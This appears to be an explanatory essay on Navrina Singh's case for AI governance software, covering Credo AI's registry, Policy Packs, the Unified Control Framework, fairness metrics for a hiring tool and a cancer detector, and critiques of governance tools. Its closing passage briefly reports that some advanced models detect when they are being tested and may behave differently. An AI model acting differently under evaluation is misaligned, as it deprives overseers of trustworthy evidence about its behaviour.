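# Navrina Singh's case for putting AI governance into practice through software tools

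## What Singh argues and how her case has developed

AI governance is the work an organisation does to keep its artificial intelligence (AI) systems within the law and its own rules. It includes writing policies, making named people responsible, testing systems and recording the results. Since the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies have published many statements of ethical principles for AI, most of them calling for systems that are fair, transparent, safe and accountable. People agree far less on how a bank or hospital should apply those principles to a particular system. Navrina Singh, an engineer and company founder, argues that organisations need standard software tools for this work and need to run them continuously.

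Singh grew up in India, moved to the United States at 19 and started out as a hardware engineer. According to her speaker biography in Webex's *Governance & AI*, she spent nearly two decades building mobile, software and AI products at companies including Qualcomm and Microsoft. She founded Credo AI in March 2020. In April 2022 she announced that she would be one of the first 27 members of the US National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president (Singh, 2022, *Credo AI's Founder and CEO Navrina Singh Appointed*). Credo AI sells AI governance software, so she has a commercial stake in the approach she recommends.

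### Terms and frameworks

Singh separates two terms that many people use interchangeably. In McKinsey's *Keeping artificial intelligence real*, a podcast interview that McKinsey released on 11 October 2024, she called responsible AI an outcome, which each organisation has to define for itself, and AI governance the practice that leads there. She has not always kept to this. In her 2022 testimony to Congress she counted governance as a part of responsible AI. In Fiddler AI's *GRC in Generative AI with Navrina Singh*, an interview from 2024 with the head of a company that sells AI monitoring software, she first described responsible AI as a practice and a few minutes later as the outcome. (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance.)

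If each organisation defines the outcome, two companies can run the same software, hold their systems to different standards and both report success. Singh defends this arrangement in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), a question-and-answer piece from the Coalition for Health AI. Her example is a chatbot for patients, which might have to meet thresholds for fairness and toxic language that can differ between organisations. Software can check whether the chatbot meets a threshold, but somebody still has to judge whether the threshold is strict enough for the patients.

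Singh has also said that Credo AI "created and coined the term AI governance", but the term is older than the company. She made the claim in Masters of Scale's *How to make AI more responsible*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI that the directory podm8 dates to 27 November 2024. Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida published *A Layered Model for AI Governance* in 2017, and Allan Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* at Oxford in 2018. Dafoe meant something much broader than company practice, but Singapore's government used the phrase in the corporate sense in its Model AI Governance Framework for organisations, issued in January 2019, more than a year before Credo AI existed. Singh has made softer claims elsewhere. In *The Trust Renaissance*, Singh (2025) wrote that the company "pioneered the field", and she told CHAI that it created the AI governance "category", meaning a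 market for products sold under that name. The category claim is about who was early in a business, and the older publications do not refute it.

Singh repeatedly refers to three frameworks. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the first full version in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. In the Masters of Scale interview, Singh described the standard as including a chief ethics officer, but it lets organisations choose the job titles for the responsibilities they must assign. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024,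 is binding law. It prohibits a few uses of AI and places the heaviest duties on companies that build or use high-risk systems.

### The argument, step by step

Singh makes her case in five steps, spread over several statements. The first is that principles give limited guidance, since a company can commit to fairness without knowing which metric to compute, for which groups, or which result should stop a release. In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh, Founder and CEO, Credo AI*, Singh (2022) told a House subcommittee that many new regulations require fairness and transparency although no clear standards exist for either, so organisations have to develop and justify their own measures. Under questioning, she added that the companies she worked with did not know what "good" looked like.

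Academics had made this diagnosis before her. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, where ethical principles do seem to guide conduct. He found that AI lacked four things: common aims and duties towards the people served, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Jessica Morley and colleagues, in *From What to How* (2020), then reviewed the publicly available tools and methods for putting principles into practice. They found plenty, but the tools were unevenly spread, with many devoted to explaining a model's outputs, and most were hard for developers to use. Singh's product addresses the lack of proven methods and, through the records it keeps, a part of the lack of accountability. It does little about the lack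 of common aims and duties, because a company can own excellent software and still owe no duty to the people whose loan applications its models reject.

Singh moves from principles to risk, which she thinks depends on what an organisation uses a system for. The same language model poses different problems when it writes advertising copy and when it helps decide insurance claims. She told Fiddler AI that Credo AI's platform therefore governs each use of AI, rather than models or datasets as such, and takes account of where the customer deploys the system and whom it affects. Risk also changes over time, because developers update models, employees find new uses for them and the people they affect change. A hiring tool that passes a review in January may face quite different applicants in June, so a single review will miss problems. In the testimony, Singh said that nobody can call a system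 responsible on the basis of "one point-in-time snapshot" and that organisations have to evaluate it from design through to use.

The fourth step is about scale. Singh (2026) makes this argument most explicitly in *The Agentic Trust Moment*, which cites a forecast that by 2028 the average large enterprise will run more than 150,000 AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with limited human direction. She argues that a company with 150,000 employees governs them through onboarding and a code of conduct rather than one conversation at a time, and that agents likewise need standard rules from the moment they are deployed. The analogy leaves out the thousands of managers such a company also has, and few executives would trust a code of conduct to work without them.

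Singh concludes that governance needs standard tools that run continuously. Her earlier points don't fully support this, at least if "needs" means that nothing else would do. Her points about principles, risk and one-off reviews show that an organisation should check each system against requirements suited to its use and repeat the checks, but they don't establish who or what should do the checking. In 2011 US bank regulators told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them and continue monitoring them in use, and a bank could do much of that with people, documents and spreadsheets.

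The case for software tools depends on scale. An organisation with ten AI systems can probably manage with a competent committee, but one with several thousand, or with agents that act faster than anyone can read, can hardly manage without some automation. That automation could be scripts written by its own engineers or compliance software it already owns. In the 2025 article, however, Singh calls traditional compliance systems static and unable to keep up with AI. She also described to Fiddler AI a "last mile problem" in which engineers have monitoring tools that lawyers and risk officers cannot interpret, while the lawyers and risk officers have compliance tools that do not connect to the models. Software that translates between the two groups sounds useful, but showing that it is necessary would require comparing its users with organisations that run the same checks by other means.

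Singh does not usually claim that tools are sufficient. When the Masters of Scale interviewer raised deepfakes, she said that tooling could do "a little bit" and that the rest fell to individuals, companies and regulators. She does not dwell on the risk that a tool that checks every system against one standard rule will, if the rule is bad, apply the mistake everywhere at once.

### From 2021 to 2026

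Singh has given tools more weight over the years. They play a minor part in an early version of her argument, *AI governance's time has come. 6 ways to act now* (Silverman and Singh, 2021), which she wrote for the World Economic Forum with Karen Silverman, founder of the advisory firm the Cantellus Group. The article dates from late April 2021, since they call the European Commission's 21 April proposal for AI regulation recent, and another magazine reposted the article on 29 April.

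The two authors answer six excuses for delay. Some companies think no law obliges them to act, and the authors point to existing rules on credit reporting, privacy and discrimination. Others say it is too soon, and the authors reply that the risks arise from the way the technology generates predictions and will remain as it improves. They answer the excuse that no one else is doing it by listing organisations that had published principles and policies, including Microsoft, Salesforce, Mastercard, Cisco and the US Department of Defense. This evidence is slightly awkward, given how little Singh expects of published principles. The remaining excuses are that the job belongs to someone else, that it costs too much and that nobody knows how to do it. On the last point, the authors welcome the new tools for technical staff as "hopeful, but not enough". They say organisations also need people from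 policy, compliance, risk and audit to do the examining and oversight they already know how to do.

Their six steps are mostly about people too. An organisation should find out where it uses AI or plans to, assess goals and risks during design and afterwards, put senior executives in charge, start with a few uses, and set up a properly funded team from several departments. For each chosen use, the team should then state the purpose and limits, align its incentives with the results it wants, monitor performance continuously and document good practice. These 2021 steps already include continuous monitoring, but not buying a governance platform.

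By the House hearing of 29 September 2022, Credo AI's product had become more central to Singh's case. Her written testimony first describes the company's platform and its "Policy Packs", which are sets of requirements drawn from laws, standards and company rules. It then turns to continuous evaluation, the importance of context and public reporting. Two exchanges in the transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), tested her case. In one, Representative Jake LaTurner noted that Singh wanted benchmarks for fairness while insisting that no single measure fits all uses, and asked how Congress could regulate on that basis. She replied that standards should be specific to the context and that reporting would help the benchmarks to emerge, but did not say what the benchmarks should contain.

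Representative Bill Foster asked whether efforts to categorise and regulate AI were catching up with it at all. He contrasted a simple credit-scoring model, whose range of behaviour is large but finite, with an agent that learns from other agents. Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, said the efforts were not catching up, because the problems were exponential and the solutions linear. Singh disagreed and saw progress towards convergence on metrics and reporting.

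Her later statements put the translation of rules into software first. Singh (2023), in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, told a Senate forum on 29 November 2023 that Credo AI had learned to turn legislation into "operational code". In the McKinsey interview of October 2024, she reduced the programme to four questions, followed by constant measurement. The questions are where the organisation uses AI and whether it keeps a registry of those uses; how it measures the risks and against which values; whether the right people are accountable; and whether it has the infrastructure and tooling to do all this in a standard way at scale. Her 2021 list already included the registry, the accountable people and the monitoring, but did not list tooling separately.

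Singh's best-known image comes from her Masters of Scale interview the following month, in which she compared AI to a fast car and governance to both the brakes and the pit crew that help it win the race. She also gave chief executives a shorter list of steps: take stock of where the company uses AI, get senior leaders to agree on what good looks like, and enforce that in a standard way across the company.

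In 2026 Singh's argument came to focus on AI agents. In *Five Takeaways from Davos 2026*, Singh (2026) reported on 23 January that discussion at the World Economic Forum had moved from whether to govern AI to how, particularly through "runtime governance", which means checking and limiting what a system does while it operates. She wrote that trust breaks when an organisation cannot explain, control or own what its agents do, even if nothing has failed technically. Her remedies therefore include a named human owner for every agent and better AI literacy among staff, and she lists "systems, literacy, and tools" alongside one another. Houlihan, an executive of Ireland's investment agency, described a similar shift towards practice in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, an opinion piece of 10 November 2026. He wrote that the move from principles to implementation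 was what struck him at a privacy and AI governance conference in Seattle.

In April 2026, Singh told CHAI that the biggest shift in the field was that governance had stopped being a point-in-time activity. She had asked Congress for this change three and a half years earlier, so by her own account practice took some time to follow.

On 14 July 2026, Singh revised her case. She wrote that policies, evaluations, dashboards, review boards and review gates remain the right tools for models, applications and vendors but "do not work for agents", because agents act and a report written afterwards comes too late. She thereby conceded much of what Foster and Isbell had said in 2022. She also used the article to introduce a new Credo AI product, and admitted that the company does not have every answer yet. Credo AI's marketing is less guarded. *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, an unsigned invitation to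 a company event on 22 October, calls governance "the only path" to trusting AI agents.

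## From a list of AI systems to specific tasks

The first half of the process Singh recommends has changed little over the years, though her emphasis has shifted. An organisation records each AI system, its purpose and its owner. Staff find the laws, standards and company rules that apply and turn them into requirements. They then choose controls, which are actions or processes that meet a requirement, reduce a risk or both. They break each control into tasks, assign the tasks and collect evidence that someone has done them.

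For example, a clothing retailer with shops in New York City might buy a tool that scores applicants for shop manager jobs, and its recruiters might interview the highest scorers. The city's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

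### The registry and its gaps

Singh puts the registry first because all the later work depends on it. An organisation can't, for example, look up the law for a system it hasn't listed. She told CHAI that the registry should cover applications, agents, models and datasets across the organisation. Next she sorts the uses by risk and takes at least one high-risk use through the whole process, which teaches the organisation what to measure and where to find the evidence. Susannah Shattuck, Credo AI's head of product, also called visibility the first step when the company announced its AI Registry.

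Credo AI's product glossary calls each main entry a "use case", meaning a product or project in a particular setting, which may contain several models. The entry records the field of application, industry, region and type of AI, and the software uses these details to recommend which rules apply. The retailer's entry would list recruitment, retail and New York. If the analyst who fills it in puts New Jersey because the head office is there, nothing in the entry would lead the software to recommend the New York law. The analyst also becomes the owner by default, even without authority over how recruiters use the tool, but can add other owners.

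Some systems never reach the registry. Singh told Fiddler AI that the platform can register uses automatically if a customer connects it to the places where engineers store their models, and that otherwise staff have to enter them by hand. Such a connection would find a model the retailer built itself, but it would probably miss a recruiter who pastes CVs into a personal chatbot account, or a scheduling service whose supplier adds applicant ranking in an update. Such uses are called shadow AI when the organisation has not approved them or does not know about them.

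Credo AI acknowledged the difficulty when it was recruiting testers for its detection software. In an undated invitation, *Join the Shadow AI Discovery Private Preview Program*, the company states that "there's no reliable system to detect or manage shadow AI". The invitation gives two release dates, the last quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2026. On its 2026 product page, Credo AI lists shadow AI discovery as part of the registry and promises "100% AI Visibility". It offers no measurement to support the figure, and a measurement would be hard to make because the company would need to know how many systems the software had missed. Customers can't work out that number from the growth of their registries either.

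### From a law to a Policy Pack

Once the hiring tool is in the registry, the retailer has to find the rules that apply to it. Credo AI's *Questionnaire Documentation* describes an intake form on which business staff explain how, where and why they will use a system. Since March 2024, certain answers can automatically add a reviewer, a risk or a whole set of requirements to the plan for that use, according to Credo AI's *March 2024* (2024) release notes. Customers write these triggers themselves, so the retailer benefits only if someone has linked "screens job applicants" and "New York" to Local Law 144.

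That set of requirements is a Policy Pack. In 2022 Singh told Congress that the packs contained "specific technical and process requirements that an AI system must meet". A technical requirement might be a test result, and a process requirement might be an approval by the legal department. The platform connected to Credo AI Lens, the company's open-source assessment software, which could test models and datasets against a pack's requirements and help customers generate reports.

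Her description still broadly fits the product. According to Credo AI's *Policy Pack Builder Tutorial*, a pack contains controls, and each control contains requirements, which are the evidence that staff must supply. The evidence can take seven forms: free text, a choice from a list, an uploaded file, a metric with upper and lower limits, a statistical test, a data table, or a yes-or-no answer. Some controls need one set of evidence for the whole use, while others need a set for every model within it. Customers can write their own packs or copy and edit existing ones, so a pack can be a demanding test plan or little more than a questionnaire, depending on who wrote it.

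By 2026 Credo AI's ready-made packs covered the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, a standard for auditing the security of service providers. A mid-2026 list on the company's website also includes US federal guidance on government use of AI, Colorado's rules on automated decisions and guidance from US insurance regulators. The company now also offers AI agents that retrieve evidence and draft governance plans.

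Outsiders cannot easily check how well a pack represents the law behind it. In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) complain that Credo AI's packs are closed source and therefore hard to compare with their own work. They are IBM researchers presenting an open-source alternative, so they have an interest in making this criticism, though IBM also sells the packs under an agreement that Credo AI announced in April 2025. The complaint still matters because a mistake in Credo AI's reading of a law would affect every customer that relied on the pack.

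### The Unified Control Framework

*The Unified Control Framework*, by Credo AI employees Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), gives a much fuller account of how rules can become controls. They observe that companies subject to several laws and risk frameworks often do similar work several times under different names. They also consider ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework too general to guide decisions about a particular use of AI. They propose a single library of controls linked to both risks and legal requirements.

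The list divides 15 types of risk into about 50 scenarios. (The scenario counts in the paper's table add up to 51, but its appendix lists 50.) The three scenarios under fairness and bias are that a system may repeat stereotypes, that it may work worse or produce worse outcomes for some groups, and that its benefits may not reach everyone equally. Other scenarios include dependence on a single supplier and the possible welfare of AI systems. Each full entry describes the possible consequences, the people affected and the conditions that make the problem more likely.

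The legal side consists of "policy requirements", which are short restatements of what a law or standard demands, with citations to the original text. They say what an organisation must achieve and leave the method to the controls. (In the product, a requirement is a piece of evidence inside a control, so the word has a different meaning there.)

There are 42 controls, each with a description and guidance on carrying it out. A typical one, Control 1, covers access to AI systems. Under its guidance, an organisation should write an access policy, give permissions by role, set up authentication, log who gets in and review the arrangements regularly. The guidance also lists suitable evidence for these steps, such as configuration files and audit logs, and the staff who should be involved.

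Each control can address several risks and laws, each of which can call for several controls. For example, the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, which is linked to Control 9, a system for documenting AI. The same control helps with the risks of an opaque system and of users trusting it too much or too little, and it supports similar duties under the Colorado AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that sets up its documentation properly can reuse the work when another law is introduced. On average, each control addresses 4.1 risk scenarios, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, addresses eight. The 41 controls that existed at that stage therefore had about 168 links to risk scenarios, or three to four controls per scenario.

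Eisenberg and colleagues link a control to a risk when they assume that it reduces the risk by more than a negligible amount. They make this assumption without knowing how an organisation will use the system. To link controls to a legal requirement, they look for the smallest set that would be enough to comply, and specify the tasks that each control must then include.

They built the list of risks from three existing collections: the MIT AI Risk Repository, the NIST framework and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. The academic lists covered harm to society better but often left out business problems such as reliance on suppliers, while the industry lists had the opposite weakness. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to group similar risks, help fill gaps and score the descriptions for clarity, and had human experts review the results. They then wrote more than 100 controls, at least one for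 every risk, and merged those that overlapped. They had Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o draft the guidance separately, then combined the drafts by hand. One to three members of a seven-person panel reviewed the guidance for each control.

The panel consisted largely of employees of an AI governance company. The authors acknowledge that they validated the framework mainly by interviewing colleagues. They did not systematically survey people who do this work at other enterprises. Although colleagues can spot a badly worded control, they are poorly placed to judge whether a hospital or a retailer could carry it out.

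### The Colorado mapping

Eisenberg and colleagues also tried the library on the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which places duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. They restated the act as twelve requirements, eight for deployers and four for developers, and matched each one by hand to controls. The requirement that deployers disclose algorithmic discrimination when they discover it had no match, because the library covered incidents involving harmful content and privacy but had no general process for reporting incidents. They added one as Control 42. They report that 13 of 14 requirements initially had a match, but their method and appendix both give twelve requirements, which would make it 11 of 12.

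The exercise found a real gap, which counts in its favour. It shows that the finished library has at least one control for every duty identified in the act. But the same people identified the duties, wrote the controls and judged the matches, and some controls are so broad that a match was almost certain. For example, Colorado requires deployers to have a risk management policy and programme, and Control 38 is to establish an AI risk management system. Control 34 is to assess and document how a system complies with the relevant regulations, which would suit almost any law.

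Controls can also cover a legal text without reducing harm. The retailer could have a control for every line of the act while its hiring tool kept rejecting good applicants because of their race, and the mapping would look the same. Eisenberg and colleagues chose a law as their test partly because laws reflect some of the risks that governments have recognised, but that isn't evidence that the controls reduce those risks. They call the lack of any measure of risk reduction a critical limitation, and propose linking controls to records of AI incidents in future.

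### The hiring tool's tasks and evidence

The paper connects Local Law 144 to Control 14, which is to set up and apply a framework for fairness testing. The control alone would not satisfy the law. Its description calls for test data, metrics and a check for "performance disparities across demographic groups", whereas the law requires comparing how often the tool selects people from each group or scores them highly. A tool can predict job performance equally well for men and women and still recommend far fewer women. Eisenberg and colleagues recognize that the law is more specific, and they address this through the control's "configuration", the list of tasks for a particular use. Here the list must include calculating disparate impact, which compares outcomes between groups.

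The description of Control 14 also omits the law's requirements for an independent auditor, a published summary and notice to candidates. Controls 25 and 40, on disclosing the use of AI and sharing documents, seem to fit the notice and the summary, but the authors discuss only the fairness link. Someone at the retailer needs to read the law itself to check that the list is complete.

The Colorado mapping loses meaning in a similar way. The act requires deployers to complete an impact assessment covering matters such as the risk of algorithmic discrimination, the data the system uses and its known limitations. The mapping matches this duty to Control 35, a societal impact assessment covering employment, economic systems, power and culture, and leaves the legal details to the configuration. A manager who worked from the control's description alone could therefore write a thoughtful assessment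 of the wrong subject. Meaning can also get lost in the other direction. In comments on NIST's planned risk framework, Credo AI said that technical metrics often fail to translate meaningfully into policy or business requirements.

Eisenberg and colleagues make the organisation responsible for choosing the right configuration, and say that a precise method for constructing one is beyond their paper's scope. Their guidance gives default actions and only one way to meet each requirement, although they accept there are probably several. A reasonable set of tasks for the retailer might look like this.

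| Task | Form of evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect past applicants' scores, sex, and race or ethnicity | Data table | Many applicants left the personal questions blank |
| Compare outcomes between groups | Metric with limits | The retailer chose limits that its tool would pass |
| Have an independent auditor examine the tool | Uploaded report | The supplier changed the tool after the audit |
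| Publish a summary of the results | Text containing a link | Staff later took the page down |
| Notify candidates | Yes or no | Someone ticked "yes" for a notice that never went out |

The retailer chose the limits in the second row itself, because Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no pass mark. Credo AI's *Governance Plan Documentation* recommends giving every relevant control an owner and a due date. Reviewers then look at the plan and the evidence, and can approve, reject or request changes. They judge what colleagues have chosen to submit against tasks that colleagues may also have written.

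People supply much of the evidence by hand. They read a requirement in the governance software, do the work elsewhere and come back to report that they have done it, a process that Eisenberg and colleagues describe as laborious. Credo AI also lets technical staff upload evidence through code, which saves time and avoids copying errors. But a script can just as easily upload results for the wrong group of applicants, and it can't check whether a recruiter gave candidates proper notice unless another system recorded it.

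OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024) describes a real company that followed a similar path, a talent-matching startup that used the Local Law 144 pack to produce a bias audit. The case study reports full compliance within two months, and says that Credo AI staff reviewed the assessment report and suggested ways to reduce bias. It does not name the startup or give the audit's figures, so readers cannot check the result. The study also notes that the startup had information applicants had reported about themselves, which many organisations lack, though some people do not answer such questions for fear of discrimination. Using human labellers instead introduces their own biases, and software that guesses people's race or sex can repeat the biases in its training data.

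### Controls that nobody enforces

The strongest criticism of the Unified Control Framework is that the retailer could get all of this right on paper and still not enforce its controls. Parviz Shariff, an independent researcher, makes this criticism in *The Authority Resolution Framework* (August 2026). He calls the Unified Control Framework the most operationally mature work of its kind that he knows of, but objects that a control can be "perfectly mapped to the right regulation and silently unenforced". An organisation's documents may name one person as responsible while somebody else, or nobody, makes the decision.

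Shariff illustrates this with a company where a newly promoted regional director is supposed to approve large discounts. The sales staff still go to the previous director, whom they trust, and the pricing software may still list that person in its permissions. The control has stopped working even though each document is correct. At the retailer, the analyst who registered the hiring tool might move to another department. The reminder for the next audit would then go to someone who no longer works on recruitment, and the recruiters would carry on using the scores.

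He proposes to detect such gaps by comparing official approvals with emails and other records, studying who consults whom, and interviewing staff. He is promoting his own framework and has not yet tested it, so his paper gives no evidence of how often mapped controls go unenforced. The mechanism he describes is ordinary enough in large organisations to take seriously even without that evidence.

Eisenberg and colleagues would probably accept much of the criticism. In their worked example, external evaluators, not the framework, judge whether an organisation has complied. They also write that using the framework does not guarantee that enterprises meet their obligations, and that independent evaluation "remains critical". Credo AI has since added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its platform and presents it as a stronger path to independent audit. An outside audit would help the retailer,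 but Shariff's problem can still arise soon afterwards.

The paper also calls for technical mechanisms that act on AI systems directly, in addition to controls that depend on people. Credo AI's 2026 product page advertises policy enforcement for agents, but lists enforcement through software release systems and network gateways as "planned". Even when those features are available, they may not help with a hiring tool that runs on its supplier's servers. If the audit lapses, someone at the retailer has to notice and tell the recruiters to stop using the scores.

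## Measuring AI systems before and during use

The retailer's second task was to compare how its hiring tool treats different groups of applicants. Singh thinks governance depends on measurements like this one. In her McKinsey interview, she said "you can't manage things you can't measure" and called constant measurement the step that is never finished.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician often credited with the saying, called it a costly myth. The retailer could forbid recruiters to reject anyone on the score alone, or let rejected applicants appeal, without measuring anything, but it wouldn't know whether either rule had helped. A weaker claim, that an organisation needs measurements to find out whether its management works, is easier to defend and is enough for Singh's argument.

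### Outcomes and performance

Singh insists that the right measure depends on the use. In her 2022 testimony, she described two main ways to measure bias. Parity of outcomes means that a system gives a benefit to different groups at the same or a similar rate. She applies this to a model that decides who should get a loan, and calls the model unfair if it judges Black women creditworthy at a much lower rate than white men. Parity of performance means that a system works equally well for different groups. Her example is software that looks for tumours in CT scans. She sees no problem if it finds breast cancer far more often in women than in men, but it should be equally accurate for every group.

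Accuracy can also mean several things. A cancer detector can miss a tumour (a false negative) or raise a false alarm (a false positive). Singh would compare false negatives between groups, because a missed cancer can kill. For face recognition that unlocks a phone, she would focus more on false positives, which let a stranger in.

Her loan example is more contested than she suggests. A lender might reply that approvals should follow the likelihood of repayment, and that lending to people who will default harms them too. A better model would not settle this argument, because the two kinds of parity usually conflict when the groups differ.

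A hiring tool has parity of performance if it recommends the same share *t* of suitable candidates and the same share *f* of unsuitable ones among both men and women. If a share *p* of a group is suitable, the tool recommends *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of that group, which equals *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*. Two groups with different values of *p* will therefore get different recommendation rates unless *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool can't tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The retailer also has to estimate *p*, perhaps from old performance reviews, and the managers who wrote them may have been biased.

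### Two invented examples

If the retailer's tool selects 40 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men for interview, the selection rates are 20% and 30%, and the impact ratio is the first divided by the second, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, which US employment regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8.

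The ratio doesn't show the cause of the difference. Perhaps 30% of the men and 20% of the women had managed a shop before, and the tool picked exactly those people. Or perhaps it marks down anyone with a gap in employment, which affects more mothers than fathers. The retailer would have a much better defence in the first case, though it should still ask whether a new manager really needs the experience. The ratio also doesn't show how many people applied. Selecting 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men also gives 0.67, but moving one place from a man to a woman would make those rates equal.

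Selecting 48 women would not show that the tool is fair either, since it could reach that total while selecting hardly any Black women. Kaye and Dixon (2023) describe this problem, which researchers call "fairness gerrymandering", in *Risky Analysis*. New York's rules for Local Law 144 offer some protection because they require figures for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

In the other example, a cancer detector finds 90 of 100 cases in one group and 75 of 100 in another. The hospital could close the gap by making the detector worse for the first group, but it would then miss 15 more cancers. It could make the detector more sensitive for the second group, but more healthy people would then have false alarms and perhaps biopsies. If doctors working alone would find only 60 of the 100 cases in the second group, switching the detector off until the gap closes would also lead to more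 deaths.

Whether a system passes can depend on what is compared. The examples below use the same two systems and divide the smaller rate by the larger each time.

| Comparison | Rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | Women 20%, men 30% | 0.67 |
| Applicants rejected | Men 70%, women 80% | 0.88 |
| Cancers found | Second group 75%, first group 90% | 0.83 |
| Cancers missed | First group 10%, second group 25% | 0.40 |

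With a limit of 0.8, the hiring tool fails on selections and passes on rejections, while the detector passes on cancers found and fails on cancers missed. An analyst can therefore determine whether either system passes by choosing which row to use. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on AI impact assessments, argues that organisations have to justify their choice of metric, and that reporting every possible metric does not solve the problem because somebody still has to decide which one counts.

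In her testimony, Singh gave companies a large part in that decision. She said assessors should consult the organisation building a system about acceptable performance metrics, and that Credo AI agrees the exact fairness metrics with its customers. She later told McKinsey that companies were bringing other people into discussions of their values, "most importantly, impacted users", though she didn't say what happens when those users disagree with the company. According to Kaye and Dixon, under Chile's guidance on buying AI for government, the public body should determine the metrics rather than the seller. The retailer's applicants have no public buyer acting for them, which is a good reason for legislators and courts to set the limits in hiring. For the detector, patients and doctors should have a say in how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer found.

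### Credo AI Lens

Credo AI once offered a free tool for calculating such figures. The company blog post *Credo AI Lens* (Puletti, 2023) describes a Python package that let data scientists run many existing open-source tests from one place. Users loaded a model and test data, added "evaluators" for the qualities they wanted to assess, and ran them. They could then export the results to Credo AI's platform as evidence.

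The evaluators covered both of Singh's kinds of parity. They also looked for proxies, data that stand in for a sensitive characteristic, as a postcode can for race. Shattuck's slides in *Building Responsible AI* list disparate impact, the comparison in the hiring example, and equal opportunity difference, which would be 15 percentage points for the cancer detector. The slides also list tests of language models for toxicity and profanity.

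The company has stopped maintaining Lens. Credo AI (2021) opened the public code repository in December 2021, last changed it in June 2024 and has since archived it with a notice that the project is "no longer maintained". The last release was on 3 May 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *credo-ai / credoai_lens* (2025). People who come across Lens elsewhere could miss this, because other descriptions can be out of date. In April 2026 OECD's *Credo AI Lens*, an entry in a public catalogue of tools, still described it in the present tense.

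Puletti argued that an assessment tool must be fully transparent to be trustworthy, since outsiders can find errors in open code. People can still read the old code, but nobody at Credo AI is correcting it. Singh told Fiddler AI in an interview that the platform gathers evidence from the monitoring tools customers already run. The accuracy of the figures therefore depends on those tools.

Singh does not think such figures are enough. In a 2022 TechTarget interview, *AI risk management puts ML code, data science in context*, she said that giving engineers a view of technical measurements "is not auditing", because an audit needs a standard to check against. The article also describes how Credo AI turned technical results into risk and compliance scores for managers. Scores are easier to read, but a single score for the cancer detector could hide the difference between missing 10% and missing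 25%.

### Faults in the measuring tools

The World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit organisation, published Kaye and Dixon's report in December 2023. They surveyed more than 30 AI governance tools and related documents, and examined in detail the 18 that fully met their definition of a governance tool. They looked for three methods that scholars had criticised: the four-fifths rule, and SHAP and LIME, two techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Seven of the 18 tools (the report's "more than 38%") mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of these methods. VentureBeat reported that these tools included "faulty fixes". All 18 came from governments and multilateral organisations, so the finding is not about Credo AI's product.

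"Faulty fixes" is a harsh description of what Kaye and Dixon counted. They included Chile's standard terms for buying AI because the terms mention LIME as a possible way to explain results. They included a US Government Accountability Office framework because it gives AI Fairness 360, a package IBM originally developed, as an example of guidance to consider. One method in that package draws on the four-fifths rule. Kaye and Dixon did not test whether any of the seven tools had led an agency to a wrong decision. The figure therefore measures how far contested methods had spread through official guidance by 2023, and is little evidence of the harm they did.

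Their argument about measures used outside their original purpose is stronger. The four-fifths rule began as a rough check on hiring in the United States. Even there, the head of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law warned in June 2023 that differences small enough to pass the rule could still amount to disparate impact. Programmers have nevertheless written the 80% threshold into general fairness software, which people now use outside hiring and in other countries. The cancer detector shows how badly this can go, since its ratio of 0.83 for cancers found would pass the threshold. Lens used SHAP for its explanations, so it would probably have met the review's broad criterion too.

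In a follow-up, *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared how organisations had used such tools in Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concluded that the tools need proper assessment before release, but that some shortcomings may appear only in use. Singh says much the same about AI systems, and the point applies equally to the software she sells.

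*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) analysed 37 publications and found that most evaluations of responsible AI tools examined whether they were easy to use, while few examined whether they changed how people develop AI. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for such evaluations, so a tool that works well for them might have no effect on a reluctant engineer.

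*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Only two included controlled experiments, but the review left out papers that tested a tool without studying practitioners, so there may be others. Companies had adopted more toolkits, but few of the tools suited particular products and industries, which Singh considers essential.

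Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* that the measures have had less scrutiny than the systems. Still, the realistic alternative to an imperfect tool may be no measurement at all. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, some teams had no fairness metrics and several others inferred fairness from overall accuracy. A team that judged the cancer detector this way would see that it found 165 of 200 cases (82.5%) but miss the gap between the groups.

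### Monitoring a system in use

Even a well-chosen test before release covers only one version of a system and one set of people. Some advanced models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently, which weakens the evidence from these tests.

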